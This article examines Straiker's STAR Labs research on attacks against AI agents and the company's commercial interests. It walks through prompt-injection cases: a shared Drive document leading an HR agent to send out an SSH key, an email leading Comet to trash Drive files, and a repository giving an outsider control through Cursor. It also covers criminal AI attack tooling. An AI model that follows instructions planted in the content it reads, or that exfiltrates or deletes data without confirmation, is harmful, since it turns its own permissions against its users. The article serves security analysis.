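# Straiker's blog and STAR Labs research on attacks against AI agents

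## The company, its research team and the market for AI-agent security

Straiker is a California company that sells security software for AI agents, which are language models that can use other software to do things like read email, delete files or run code. Ankur Shah and Sreenath Kurupati founded it in 2024. Its research team, STAR Labs, studies how attackers can turn agents against their users and how criminals use AI in their own operations. The team publishes its findings on the company's blog, which also carries product announcements, opinion pieces and news of awards. Many of the findings concern well-known products, including the coding agents Cursor and Claude Code and the AI browser Perplexity Comet.

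### Agents, tools and prompt injection

A language model can only produce text, so the developer of an AI assistant gives it tools, which are functions or connected services it can call, such as a mail account or a file search. When a user asks the assistant to summarise the morning's inbox, the model writes a request for the messages in a fixed format. Ordinary software carries out the request and adds the text of the messages to the model's input. The model then either calls another tool or writes its summary. Many developers connect tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard that lets a program called an MCP server offer tools to any agent that follows the standard.

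Now suppose an attacker sent one of the messages and included an instruction telling the assistant to find the recent invoices and send them to an outside address. A human reader would see a strange email. The model receives the developer's standing instructions, the user's request and the contents of the mailbox as one long sequence of tokens, the word fragments that language models process. Markers show where each part begins, and developers train models to give some parts more authority than others, but training doesn't guarantee that they will. A programmer can send a database the command and the data separately, and the database will then never run the data as a command, whatever words are in it. A language model has no separate channel for data. If it treats the attacker's sentence as part of its task, it outputs a call to the search tool and then a call to the sending tool, and the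 surrounding software executes both with the user's permissions.

Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions instead of its user's or operator's. It is called indirect when the attacker hides the text in material that the agent reads, such as an email, a document or a code file. Sending the invoices to someone who should not have them is exfiltration. Researchers also call an attack like this one "zero-click" because the victim opens no link or attachment, although the user in the example did have to ask for the summary that triggered the attack.

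Asking a model directly whether it would do harm reveals little about this weakness. *A 30-model benchmark on tool-use exfiltration under naturalistic prompt injection* explains that leading models refuse direct requests to help steal credentials, but in real use someone asks the model to summarise a document, the model already has credentials and tools, and only the document implies the harmful step. Agents can also leak data without an attacker. Baek, Noh and colleagues (2026), at the Korean and Singaporean AI safety institutes, tested agents on 12 realistic tasks, in areas such as customer support and web automation, with no attacker and only benign requests. They chose that design because most earlier work on leakage had studied only deliberate attacks, which are also STAR Labs' main subject.

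### Company history and products

Shah came to Straiker from Palo Alto Networks, one of the largest security companies, where he ran the Prisma Cloud business. Kurupati had founded Cyberfend, a fraud-detection firm, and led AI and security research at Akamai after Akamai bought it. *Straiker Launches with $21 Million to Safeguard AI* (Shah and Kurupati, 2025) announced the company on 27 March 2025, with initial funding from Lightspeed and Bain Capital Ventures. An award page, The Hacker News' *Straiker* (2026), gives March 2025 as the founding date. That date is hard to reconcile with the launch announcement, in which the company already had two products on general sale and endorsements from security chiefs at People AI, Coupa and EnterpriseDB.

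The second round, on 29 June 2026, raised $64 million and brought total funding to $85 million, according to Shah and Kurupati (2026) in *Straiker Raises $64M Series A to Secure the Agentic Workforce*. They list four lead investors: Marathon Management Partners, Citi Ventures, Illuminate Financial and Workday Ventures. Lightspeed and Bain Capital Ventures invested again, and Marathon's founding partner, Gokul Rajaram, joined the board. Arghire, in *Straiker Raises $64 Million for AI Security Platform*, also reports that the four firms led the round together, while The Next Web's *Straiker raises $64M to secure the AI agents running your company* (2026) names Marathon as the sole lead.

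Everything known about the company's growth comes from the company. Shah and Kurupati say that run-rate revenue, meaning current revenue projected over a full year, rose more than 15-fold in less than a year, and that their customers include Fortune 500 companies and frontier AI labs. They give no amounts, so revenue could have risen from $200,000 to just over $3 million, or from $2 million to just over $30 million. The Hacker News lists 10 to 49 employees and puts two-thirds of them on the research team, which would be about seven to 33 people.

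Straiker sells three products, which Shah describes as stages of one process. Discover AI finds the agents running inside a company and works out which tools and data each can reach. Straiker launched it in March 2026, a year after the other two, and says its catalogue covers more than 17,000 MCP servers, which customers can allow or block.

Ascend AI does red teaming, which means attacking a system with its owner's permission to find its weaknesses. According to The Hacker News' *Straiker Ascend AI* (2026), it first takes in the customer's description of the application, including the standing instructions and the list of tools. It then probes the MCP servers, databases and other infrastructure that the agent can reach, and finally it attacks. The attacks are carried out by other language models, some without safety training and some with extra training for the purpose, which adapt to the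 target's responses. The product repeats its tests as the customer's agent changes, to check that earlier fixes still hold.

Defend AI is a runtime guardrail, which means it monitors an agent while the agent works and blocks actions the software classifies as dangerous. At the launch in 2025, Shah and Kurupati described its engine as a set of small, specially trained models chosen for precision and speed. The company has since published accuracy figures for it and, in August 2026, added a "kill switch" for shutting down agents that misbehave.

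Shah argues that agents need a separate class of security product because older tools try to keep intruders out, whereas the new problem is "an authorized entity behaving in an unauthorized way." He said this to Zec in *Securing enterprise agents*, an interview that his investor Citi Ventures published. In the inbox example, the email assistant is allowed to read the mailbox and to send mail, so a system that checks only permissions would not flag either step. Shah advises companies to begin with an inventory of their agents, which is sensible whoever supplies the inventory.

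Straiker also says that frontier AI labs pay it for testing before they release their models. On its award page for Ascend AI, The Hacker News presents this work as the company's main advantage because it lets the researchers see new attack techniques before they are public. The page does not name any of the labs.

### The blog

Vinay Pidathala, Amanda Rousseau and Dan Regalado are among the researchers who write STAR Labs' investigations. Straiker collects the team's research on a page that has nine posts from March to December 2025 and 14 from February to October 2026. The subjects change considerably over that time.

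The earliest posts are general essays. One discusses "Language-Augmented Vulnerabilities in Applications" (LAVA), Straiker's name for flaws that an attacker exploits through language an agent reads. In May 2025 the team wrote about getting past the filters of more than 20 chatbots with a trick based on yearbook quotes, and about a way for outsiders to reach MCP servers inside a private network. In August it wrote about agents with access to people's files, describing an email that could leak a Google Drive. In September it published its first report on a tool for attackers, Villager.

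In 2026 STAR Labs turned mainly to coding agents, publishing research on Cursor, Claude Code and Google's Antigravity. Attacks on these agents can do more damage because a coding agent runs commands on its user's computer. The owner of an email assistant might lose some documents to an injection, but a similar injection against a coding agent can give the attacker remote code execution, the ability to run programs on someone else's machine. Criminal campaigns became the other main subject, from fake download pages for Claude Code in May to the group CyberCartel in October. The team also released Andromeda, an open-source framework for red teams, in July and presented Heimdall, a sealed environment for testing risky agents, in September.

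Research is a small part of what the blog publishes. Its main index lists 24 posts between 3 September and 2 December 2026. Four are labelled "STAR Labs Research", and five announce awards or listings by analysts. The STAR Labs label leaves out a little of the research, such as a 1 December post, filed under "Benchmarking", that introduces Leeroy, an open set of 50 scenarios that test whether models stay within the permissions users give them.

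Leeroy is one of eight posts from November and early December. Only one is labelled as research. It describes how attackers used malicious scripts from Optimizely, a supplier of website-testing software, to try to steer iPhones toward two kits of ready-made exploits. An opinion piece of 2 December warns about ARTEX, an AI-powered attack tool. The other five cover a guide to OpenAI's GPT-6.2 models, hosting in Europe and India, detection results for Defend AI, a partnership with the software company TrueFoundry, and advice on turning Ascend AI's findings into rules for Defend AI.

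The mixture also occurs within single posts. *Gartner Just Published the Hype Cycle for Agentic AI Security* (Heng, 2026) reports an analyst listing, adds a STAR Labs statistic and then praises the three products. The analyst firm Intellyx (2026) identified Amy Heng as Straiker's head of marketing when it gave the company an award.

### Competitors, acquisitions and analyst listings

Other security companies, including Zenity Labs, Cato Networks, LayerX and Mindgard, also have teams that publish this kind of work. Their market is young and growing fast. Gartner (2026), a research and advisory firm that many corporate buyers consult, estimates spending on securing AI at $2.8 billion in 2026 and forecasts $4.8 billion for 2027 and almost $7.7 billion for 2028. It also expects access-control weaknesses and prompt injection to account for more than half of successful attacks on AI agents by 2029.

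Zec, an investor, puts the "AI cybersecurity" market at $25 billion today and forecasts $94 billion by 2030, with growth of 24% a year. These figures are larger than Gartner's, but the category is presumably wider and may include security products that merely use AI. They are also inconsistent, because at 24% a year $25 billion would grow to only about $59 billion in four years.

Gartner expects larger security companies to buy many of the startups, and acquisitions have begun. Check Point (2025), an established security vendor, announced in September 2025 that it had agreed to acquire Lakera, which protects AI applications and agents. In March 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced that it was acquiring Promptfoo, whose software helps companies find and fix weaknesses in AI systems during development, and that it would build the technology into Frontier, its platform for running agents. Palo Alto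 Networks (2026), Shah's former employer, quotes a report in which Gartner credits the company's purchases of Portkey, Koi Security, Chronosphere and CyberArk with widening its AI security platform and calls the company the "Company to Beat" in the field.

These deals threaten Straiker, though it could also be acquired itself. According to The Next Web, the main risk to the whole category is that large vendors will add the same features to suites their customers already own. OpenAI's purchase poses a different risk, because companies that build their agents on OpenAI's platform may get security testing from OpenAI itself.

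Straiker's blog often mentions Gartner, usually with the phrase "Sample Vendor". A Gartner Hype Cycle charts how mature and widely adopted a set of technologies is. Each technology has a written profile with a definition, a maturity rating, obstacles and recommendations. According to Sangfor, another security vendor that advertises such listings, the profile ends with Sample Vendors "where relevant". A listing therefore means that Gartner's analysts regard the company as an example of a firm selling that kind of technology, but it does not rank the companies listed. Zenity (2026) announced its own place in the same Hype Cycle for Agentic AI in the same month as Heng's post.

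Gartner's *Content Compliance Policy* restricts how vendors may advertise their inclusion in its research. They must add a disclaimer that Gartner endorses no company or product. They may write that Gartner "named" or "recognized" them, but not that it "featured" or "highlighted" them, and they may not suggest that inclusion is an award. Straiker's headlines use the permitted verbs. Heng goes further in the body of her post, writing that analyst recognition does not happen "without a product that delivers". The "High" benefit rating she cites applies to agentic AI security as a technology, so every vendor on the list could cite it. Straiker's designation in September 2026 as a "Pioneer" in Gartner's Emerging Market Quadrant for AI Application Security is somewhat more meaningful, because Gartner uses evaluation criteria to place companies in that quadrant.

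### The commercial conflict of interest

Straiker earns more when companies worry about attacks on their agents, and its researchers supply some of the evidence for that worry. The company is open about this connection, writing of the STAR team's work that "we weaponize our findings to build defenses". The connection also affects when Straiker publishes figures. In April 2026, Heng published the STAR Labs finding that 91% of successful attacks on productivity agents, which handle email and documents, ended in silent exfiltration, and gave a sample size of 67. Shah and Kurupati repeated the percentage in June when they announced their funding, and offered readers a waitlist for the full report, due in July. Straiker therefore used the figure in marketing for three months before buyers could read the study.

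A commercial interest like this is unlikely to make a firm invent an attack on a named product, because the product's maker can try to reproduce the attack and has good reason to announce a failure. The interest is more likely to affect which attempts the firm publishes, how typical it calls them, and what remedy it proposes. Someone with nothing to sell might tell the owner of the email assistant to require approval before it sends mail. A vendor of runtime guardrails has a reason to recommend a guardrail instead, even where the cheaper change would be enough.

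Someone has to look for flaws in AI agents, and security vendors have both the access and the motive. The makers of agents know their products best, but flaws embarrass them. A security company sees how its customers connect agents to their data, and it can pay specialists to spend weeks on one product. According to The Hacker News, Straiker's researchers came from Microsoft, Meta, the US Department of Defense and the security firms FireEye and Mandiant, among other places. Public bodies also study agents, as the work of Baek and colleagues shows, but a government institute that measures ordinary leakage is not looking for new vulnerabilities in a particular browser.

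Straiker's paid testing for AI labs probably gives it early knowledge of new attacks. But a company whose model appears in a STAR Labs post could be a paying client, and readers cannot tell because Straiker does not name the labs. One relationship is public. According to its *newsroom*, Straiker became an OpenAI "Select Partner" in August 2026, five months after OpenAI announced its purchase of Promptfoo.

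Some of the outside praise for Straiker also comes from interested parties. Fortune has put Straiker on its Cyber 60 list of security startups three years in a row, and Straiker's *awards and recognition* notes that Fortune produces the list with Lightspeed, which has backed Straiker since its launch. Workday, whose venture arm invested in the June funding round, took on Straiker in October to test agents for Workday's customers.

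The Hacker News, a widely read security news site, reports on STAR Labs' findings and in June 2026 named Straiker best cybersecurity startup and Ascend AI best AI security testing platform. The award pages read like Straiker's own sales copy. The Hacker News credits Ascend AI with "the highest attack simulation success rate in the industry" without naming any product it outperformed. It also says Ascend AI has a store of data that no competitor could match by building a better interface. An article on the site about a STAR Labs discovery is good evidence that the discovery attracted attention, but it counts as a second source only if the reporter tested the attack or got a response from the product's maker.

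## Three attacks on working agents

Between August 2025 and April 2026, STAR Labs published attacks on an HR assistant, the AI browser Comet and the code editor Cursor. The attacks stole a login key, deleted files and gave an outsider control of a developer's computer. Only Cursor's maker is known to have responded, by fixing the flaw.

### An HR assistant connected to Google Drive

*The Silent Exfiltration* (Rousseau, Regalado and Pidathala, 2025) describes tests of Straiker customers' agents, which ran on various language models. The researchers attacked the agents in the customers' own environments, with Gmail inboxes that received real mail, Drive folders of personnel files and calendars full of meetings. They simulated four sources of attack: an insider who instructs the agent directly; an outsider who hides text in emails, invitations or files; a hostile website; and a compromised plug-in.

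About 30–40% of their attempts to steal emails, files or calendar data succeeded. So did 25–35% of attempts to manipulate the agent's instructions, for example to make it install a browser extension, and 15–20% of attempts to map the system by extracting the agent's hidden instructions or technical details of its environment.

Rousseau and colleagues do not give the number of attempts, customers or models. If 7 of 20 attempts succeed, the observed rate is 35%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 18% to 57%. With 70 successes in 200 attempts, the range narrows to 29% to 42%. They also do not separate the rates by attacker, so a company cannot use them to estimate its risk from a stranger's email. Rates can differ widely between attackers. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed on about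 0.05% of direct attacks, but that GPT-5.6 failed more often when the attack arrived through tools or outside content.

The rates are also old for this field. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection* reports that no attack on Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 129 browser scenarios. In a more general test by the security firm Gray Swan, attackers succeeded 2.0% of the time after 15 attempts. Anthropic gives the number of browser scenarios, so readers can estimate how high the true success rate might be. If the scenarios were independent, a true rate of 2.3% would produce no successes in 129 scenarios only about one time in 20.

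Straiker researchers rebuilt a theft in their lab to show how it works, using an agent that answers employees' HR questions. The agent could search Google Drive and the web, read PDFs, use HR and finance systems, and query a database of employees. Its access depended on the user's role, so ordinary employees could see only their own leave, expenses and documents.

The attacker shared a document with an employee, and it stayed in the employee's Drive. Later the employee asked the agent to find a guide to securing Linux computers and check that it worked. The agent found the attacker's document and followed its preliminary steps. It searched the Drive for an SSH key, a file that lets its holder log in to servers, and sent the key to an outside website. The document had presented this transfer as a compliance requirement. The role-based controls did not stop the theft because the key was in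 the employee's own Drive and the agent was allowed to read it.

### What "zero-click" means

The attack that Rousseau and colleagues show step by step differs from the one in the post's headline. It begins when an employee makes a request, and the agent has no email tool on its list. They also suggest that the employee opened the shared document beforehand. The headline describes a "zero-click" attack that can leak a Google Drive with one email. In the post's opening example, a chief executive never opens an email, but an agent reads it and sends out files within seconds. In a later summary, the agent leaks whole email threads while summarising incoming mail. Rousseau and colleagues may have seen the inbox version at a customer, but they do not show its steps.

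In older security usage, a zero-click attack needs nothing from the victim. The usual example is a text message that takes over a phone as it arrives. Researchers who study agents use the term more loosely, and can include attacks that require the victim to give the agent a task. Zenity (2026), for example, calls an attack "0-click" that starts when a user asks an agent to accept a calendar invitation. The distinction is important for someone defending a company, because an agent that processes every incoming email is always exposed, while one that works on request is exposed only when a request leads it to the hostile text.

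EchoLeak, an earlier zero-click attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot, also depended on a request from the user. Researchers at Aim Security found in January 2025 that a single email could make Copilot send confidential data to an attacker's server. The recipient did not have to open the email. The attack began when they asked Copilot about a subject the email mentioned, according to SecurityWeek's *'EchoLeak' AI Attack Enabled Theft of Sensitive Data via Microsoft 365 Copilot*. An attacker could pick a common subject, such as leave of absence. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) assumes only that the victim occasionally uses Copilot in ordinary work. Few employees ask for a Linux security guide, so the HR attack would need a better-chosen victim or a more popular subject.

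Rousseau and colleagues write that their findings "go further" than EchoLeak, partly because the data left the organisation and the agent could reach other tools, such as Google Drive. EchoLeak was similar on both points. It also sent data to the attacker's server, and according to Cybersecurity Dive the data could have included anything Copilot had access to, such as OneDrive documents and Teams conversations. The Straiker researchers add that an attacker could keep extracting data with follow-up messages, but they demonstrate only a single theft.

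EchoLeak is the better-established finding because Microsoft confirmed it. The company fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025, rated it critical in a public advisory in June, and thanked Aim for reporting it. Reddy and Gujral say Microsoft had no evidence that anyone had used the attack. The HR agent in Straiker's lab had no outside maker who could confirm or fix its flaw, and the researchers do not say whether the customers changed their agents.

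### Comet and the deleted Drive files

Perplexity's Comet is a web browser with an assistant that can operate pages and connected accounts for the user. *From Inbox to Wipeout* (Rousseau, 2025) describes a user who had connected Comet to Gmail and Google Drive, so the assistant could read email and move, rename or delete files. The user asked Comet to check the inbox and complete all recent organisation tasks. An attacker posing as a colleague had sent an email that politely asked the recipient to tidy the Drive by deleting loose files and files of certain types, then to check the result. Comet moved the user's files to the trash without asking for confirmation.

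Rousseau compares this to the 2014 attack on Sony Pictures, in which malware permanently wiped the company's hard drives. Comet's user, however, had a good chance of recovering the files. Google keeps trashed files for 30 days, during which people they were shared with can still open them. In a company account, an administrator can restore files for up to 25 days after they leave the trash, as Google (2020) explained when it introduced the 30-day limit. This gives a company up to 55 days to notice the loss, but only 25 if the agent also empties the trash. Rousseau recommends that companies stop agents from emptying the trash without confirmation, but does not report that Comet emptied it.

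After analysing the attack runs, Rousseau concluded that agents object less when a request looks like tidy, step-by-step office work, and that a polite tone makes them more likely to comply. The post does not include the number of runs, the success rate or any trial of the same request in a blunt tone. The email combined a polite tone, a numbered list and an ordinary chore, so any of the three could explain why the attack worked.

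Rousseau cites a question-answering experiment as support, while acknowledging that it did not test agents. In *Mind Your Tone*, Dobariya and Kumar (2025) asked ChatGPT-4o 50 multiple-choice questions in five tones. The model answered 80.8% correctly when the wording was very polite and 84.8% when it was very rude, a difference of two questions in 50. If anything, politeness slightly reduced its accuracy, and accuracy on a quiz has no obvious connection with willingness to delete files. A later paper with the same main title (2026) reports that Gemini 2.5 Flash responded best to a threatening tone.

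Threats have also worked on Comet. Perplexity hired the security firm Trail of Bits to test the browser before launch, and one of the successful attacks in the April 2025 audit threatened the agent, according to the firm's *Using threat modeling and prompt injection to audit Comet* (2026).

A broader version of Rousseau's claim, that a believable pretext helps, has better support. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) observes that the most effective real attacks increasingly resemble social engineering, which means deceiving people with plausible stories. Its example is a businesslike email about a company restructuring, an attack that outside researchers reported in 2025. In testing, the email worked 50% of the time when the user asked ChatGPT to research the day's emails.

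### The dispute over prompt injection

Rousseau calls the email to Comet's user a hidden prompt injection. The Hacker News writes that the attack relied on neither prompt injection nor a jailbreak (wording that gets a model to break its safety rules). They disagree because the user's request was so broad. In a typical injection, the user asks for one thing, such as a summary, and the hostile text contains instructions for another. Comet's user had asked it to carry out any organisation tasks in the inbox, and it carried out one from this email, so the email was not an injection if that term requires overriding the user's instructions.

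OpenAI's definition covers instructions in outside content that try to make a model do "something the user did not ask for". The user had asked Comet to do tasks, but presumably not a stranger's, so the attack fits. Simon Willison, the programmer who coined the term "prompt injection", has used a simpler test. In August 2026 Willison (2026) agreed with a reader that a different attack was not a classic prompt injection, because the model had never followed malicious instructions from the website involved. Comet did follow malicious instructions from the email, so the attack was a prompt injection by this test.

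The broader definitions are more useful in practice. A company that accepted the narrow one might buy a filter that looks for attempts to override the user, and that filter would not flag a polite note about tidying up. OpenAI says filters for incoming text usually miss well-developed attacks, because detecting them is as hard as detecting a lie, often without the necessary context.

The user's request was also part of the problem. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* advises people against asking an agent to review their email and take whatever action is needed, which is close to what Rousseau's user did.

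### Perplexity's responses to security researchers

Rousseau does not say whether Straiker told Perplexity about the attack before publishing it. Neither the post nor The Hacker News' report includes a reply from Perplexity, and the company does not appear to have replied elsewhere. The evidence for the attack is therefore Straiker's own account and screenshots.

Perplexity has answered other researchers, though not consistently. In August 2025 it said it had worked with the browser company Brave to fix a flaw in Comet. PPC Land's *Comet browser faces multiple security vulnerabilities from prompt injection* reports that Brave found more ways to inject instructions two months later. On 27 August 2025 the security company LayerX told Perplexity that a specially made link could make Comet send a user's email and calendar to an attacker. Perplexity replied that it could not identify any security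 impact and marked the report "Not Applicable".

Another firm, SquareX, reported a hidden interface in Comet that could run commands on the user's computer. A Perplexity spokesperson told TechRadar that the report was "entirely false". SquareX says Perplexity then changed the browser without announcing it.

Zenity Labs, the research team of Straiker's competitor Zenity, got much further. On 22 October 2025 it reported that a calendar invitation could lead Comet to send out files from the user's computer. Zenity Labs' *PerplexedBrowser* gives the dates. Bugcrowd, which handled the report, gave it the highest severity rating in November. Perplexity acknowledged the flaw on 4 December, the day Straiker published its Comet attack, and issued a fix on 23 January 2026. Zenity found a way around the fix within four days. On 13 February, 114 days after its report, it confirmed that a second fix worked,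 and it waited until March to publish.

Perplexity's fix blocks the agent from opening local files, whatever instructions it receives. The company also made Comet stricter about asking users to confirm sensitive actions. That change might also have prevented the Drive deletions, but Zenity tested only access to local files.

These decisions don't seem to follow a rule. LayerX and Zenity both showed private data reaching an attacker, but Perplexity dismissed one report and treated the other as critical. Browser makers also disagree with each other about what counts as a flaw. After Cato Networks reported HashJack, an attack that hides instructions in web addresses, Perplexity and Microsoft patched their browsers. Google classified the behaviour as intended and declined to fix it, according to The Hacker News.

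Outsiders have little other information about Comet's safety. The AI Agent Index, a catalogue hosted at MIT, found a programme for reporting flaws but no published safety evaluations or outside tests. One exception is the account by Trail of Bits, in which Perplexity's security lead, Kyle Polley, says the audit helped the company "identify and close these gaps before launch". But Brave and Zenity found prompt injection flaws in Comet after the launch.

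### NomShub and the Cursor code editor

Developers who use Cursor often work with other people's repositories (shared folders of code and documentation). In an attack Straiker named NomShub, instructions in a malicious repository could lead Cursor's agent to give an outsider access to the developer's machine. According to SecurityWeek's *Cursor AI Vulnerability Exposed Developer Devices*, the developer only had to open the repository in Cursor. On a Mac, the outsider could then reach all the files, run commands and return later. Straiker says a company watching its network traffic would have had almost no chance of noticing the attack.

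SecurityWeek gives no success rate, so it is unclear how reliably the agent followed the instructions. A low rate would be less reassuring here than for the HR assistant, because a single success gives the attacker control of the whole computer.

Straiker found the flaws in January 2026 and reported them to Cursor in early February. Cursor included a fix in version 3.0, and Straiker published its findings on 3 April. Researchers commonly delay publication so that users can update before criminals learn of a weakness. SecurityWeek does not quote Cursor, but the fix makes NomShub the best supported of the three attacks, because Cursor had little reason to release one unless the flaws were real.

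Cursor reportedly took seven months to fix another flaw, compared with about two for NomShub. Mindgard's *Cursor IDE Binary Planting Code Execution* (2026) describes a conventional flaw, unrelated to the language model, that also let a malicious repository run a program on the developer's computer. Mindgard reported it on 15 December 2025. According to Forkast, the reporting service HackerOne first closed the report as "Informative and out of scope", then reopened it after the researchers objected. Cursor reportedly fixed the flaw without an announcement on 13 July 2026, a day before Mindgard published.

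Posts by Straiker from September and October 2026 report similar weaknesses in another coding agent, Claude Code.

### Untrusted text, broad permissions and no confirmation

Willison (2025), in *Breaking down 'EchoLeak'*, attributes leaks of this kind to a "lethal trifecta": an agent has access to private data, reads malicious text and can send data out. The HR assistant fits this description, but Comet's deletions do not because no data left the user's account. OpenAI uses a more general scheme that covers all three attacks, in which the attacker needs a way to influence the agent and the agent has an ability that is dangerous in the wrong circumstances. The HR assistant's dangerous ability was sending data to a website, Comet's was deleting files and Cursor's was running commands.

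Users want these abilities because a browser assistant that cannot delete anything is not much help with a messy Drive, and a coding agent has to run code to test it. The agents could still have asked for approval before doing something harmful, but they didn't in any of the three attacks. The HR assistant asked the employee for permission to go ahead with the Linux security changes only after it had sent the key.

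## Reports on malicious tools and criminal groups

STAR Labs staged the attacks on the HR assistant, Comet and Cursor itself, so its researchers knew who the attacker was and what the agent had read. In other investigations, they examine things strangers left behind, such as a software package, a group of suspicious accounts or a criminal gang's database. They have to work out who made these things, how much of the work AI did and whether anyone was harmed. Outside confirmation is especially valuable here because nobody can check the findings by repeating an experiment.

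Straiker coined the term "AI-powered persistent threat" (AiPT) for attackers who run their operations with AI agents. It adapts "advanced persistent threat", the security industry's name for a skilled, well-funded group that stays inside a victim's network for months. *Cyberspike Villager* (Regalado and Rousseau, 2025) describes AiPTs as attacks in which autonomous software plans, adapts and carries out whole campaigns. Straiker also applies the label more loosely. Its detection rule for the SmartLoader malware campaign includes "AiPT", although the only sign of AI use Straiker reports is that some of the attackers' accounts looked AI-generated.

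### Villager

On 23 July 2025 a Chinese group called Cyberspike published Villager on the Python Package Index, a public library of free code. Villager automates security testing. Its operator describes a goal in ordinary language, and a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek divides it into smaller tasks. Villager carries these out with tools from Kali Linux, an operating system that includes standard security testing programs. If a task fails, the model makes a new plan. The tools run in temporary environments that erase themselves and their logs after 24 hours, which makes an attack harder to investigate.

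Regalado and Rousseau predicted that criminals would adopt Villager for real intrusions, as they had adopted Cobalt Strike, a commercial program that security teams use to imitate intruders. They reasoned that Villager is free, easy to obtain and usable by people with little skill. They illustrated its abilities with two invented scenarios but gave no success rate, so it is unclear how much an unskilled person could achieve with it.

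Straiker's researchers also point to Villager's 10,030 downloads in less than two months. This is a poor measure of how many people used Villager, and a worse one of how many were criminals. Some organisations automatically copy every package in the library, security firms download new packages to scan them, and one user's automated system may download the same package many times. The researchers presumably added to the total themselves.

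The download figures are also hard to reconcile. The total of 10,030 downloads in the 50 days between Villager's release and Straiker's report averages about 200 a day. But Regalado and Rousseau saw a little over 200 every three days during their investigation, a rate that would have produced only about 3,300 in 50 days. Perhaps most of the downloads came in a burst after the release, or perhaps one of the figures is wrong.

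Cyberspike's history is a better reason for concern. The group's 2023 product contained parts of AsyncRAT, a well-known program for secretly controlling other people's computers, and could record keystrokes and take over webcams. It also included Mimikatz, a tool for extracting passwords. The company behind Cyberspike's website had no site of its own and showed almost no sign of ordinary business. Professional security testers use Mimikatz too, so these findings don't prove that Cyberspike sold to criminals. But the product could also break into Discord accounts, which few companies would need to test.

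Regalado and Rousseau go too far when they write that Villager's "active use on VirusTotal" confirms that attackers have deployed such tools. Anyone can upload a file to VirusTotal to have antivirus programs check it. An upload shows that somebody had a copy of the file, and that person may have been a researcher. Their report identifies no victim of Villager.

A year later, Straiker reported that a criminal group was using PentAGI, a different AI framework for security testing. That fits the broader prediction that criminals would adopt such tools, but not the specific prediction about Villager.

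### SmartLoader and the copied Oura server

SmartLoader is a malware operation that researchers have known about since early 2024. It used to target people looking for pirated software. Straiker's *SmartLoader Clones Oura Ring MCP to Deploy Supply Chain Attack* (5 February 2026) reported that the operation had begun to target software developers through MCP servers.

The attackers copied a real server, written by the OpenAI engineer Tomek Korbak, that lets an AI assistant read sleep and health data from an Oura ring. Several GitHub accounts first made harmless copies. About a month later, another account published a version with a hidden malicious script and listed the earlier accounts as contributors. The attackers then submitted this version to MCP Market, a public directory, where it appeared among genuine servers.

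A developer who installed it got StealC, a program that collects saved passwords, cryptocurrency wallets and the keys to cloud services and other computers. The malware disguised itself as an audio driver so it could keep running unnoticed.

Straiker's strongest evidence is the malware, because its structure and behaviour match earlier SmartLoader attacks. Fielenbach (2026), working for the security firm Hexastrike, later reported in *Cloned, Loaded, and Stolen* that 109 fake GitHub repositories delivered SmartLoader and StealC. This is independent evidence that the operation uses this method on a large scale.

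Straiker's case against the individual accounts is weaker. It calls at least five of them fake because they were new, behaved alike and made changes around the same time. But copying public code is normal on GitHub, and some of the people who copied the harmless version may have been real developers with no part in the attack. Straiker also calls Korbak's absence from the contributor list a "smoking gun". His name could also disappear if someone uploaded the code as a new project without its history, which careless developers sometimes do. The suggested link to China rests partly on one of these accounts, so it is also uncertain.

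Straiker writes that the campaign exposed "thousands of developers", but it doesn't say how many installations or infections there were. A developer who could find the malicious server in a directory was much less exposed than one who ran it.

An MCP server that developers install on their own computers can usually do whatever their other programs can do, so this attack did not have to deceive a language model. Even an agent that resisted every prompt injection would not have protected the developers. In *Someone Cloned an Oura Ring MCP Server and Poisoned the Supply Chain*, Stafford (2026) blames the fact that "nobody's checking who actually wrote the tools we're installing."

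Anyone who installs a tool therefore has to keep trusting its author, who can add malicious code in a later update or put instructions for the agent in the tool's description. Developers often judge a project by its stars, forks and contributors, but an attacker can fake all of these. It is safer to find the project through a link from the original author and to run the tool's server where it cannot reach passwords or valuable files.

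According to Straiker's *Agentic AI Security Research & Insights*, the team also found malicious "skills" for Claude later in February on ClawHub, a site for sharing agent add-ons. Attackers reportedly used these skills with fake AI personas on Moltbook, a social network for agents, to spread cryptocurrency scams.

### CyberCartel's database

STAR Labs' most widely reported investigation concerns CyberCartel, a criminal group that attacks financial companies in Latin America. Darktrace's *Countering the Cartel* describes an earlier investigation that found nearly 40 potentially affected customer accounts and linked most of the technical evidence to CyberCartel, which seems to have been active since 2012.

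Straiker's *CARLIY0S*, published on 21 October 2026, reports that known members of CyberCartel had built an attack system, also called CARLIY0S, using commercial AI models. They worked as "Tr4nsHack Team", behind a front company called Hexagon Security Labs Mexico, and aimed the system at more than 400 banks, payment providers and other financial organisations.

Smith (2026) reports in *CyberCartel Pointed Claude and Grok Agents at 400+ Banks* that the evidence came from a snapshot of the attackers' working environment, which Straiker obtained on 24 September because of a security mistake by the group. The snapshot included scripts, model settings, attack reports and a database of stolen information. Smith does not explain the mistake, so it is unclear whether the group had left the material open to anyone or Straiker had to get past some protection.

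Vinay Pidathala, Straiker's vice president of AI security research, told Smith that the group was unlikely to have planted the material to mislead researchers, because the environment contained more than 270 detailed reports on real organisations. Straiker identified the group from online names in its code and reports, which matched those of known CyberCartel members. The group had told its models never to mention the name Tr4nsHack, but the name appeared in its reports anyway. This makes the identification more convincing, since someone planting false evidence would probably have made the name easy to find.

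The database held 4,493 records, including passwords and access keys for software services. Most were less sensitive email addresses (2,911) and account numbers (903). The other 679 were more dangerous and included 43 credentials for payment infrastructure. Mexican newspapers report that some of the data concerned SPEI, the system Mexican banks use to transfer money to one another.

Straiker has not disclosed how many of the 400 organisations the group broke into or how much money it stole. The company told Smith that it was withholding these figures while affected organisations dealt with the attacks, and that it had not checked the outcome for any individual target. The 400 organisations are therefore targets, but Tom's Hardware's *CyberCartel hacking gang used Claude and Grok AI agents to automate attacks* reported them as victims, under a headline about passwords and details stolen from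 more than 400 institutions.

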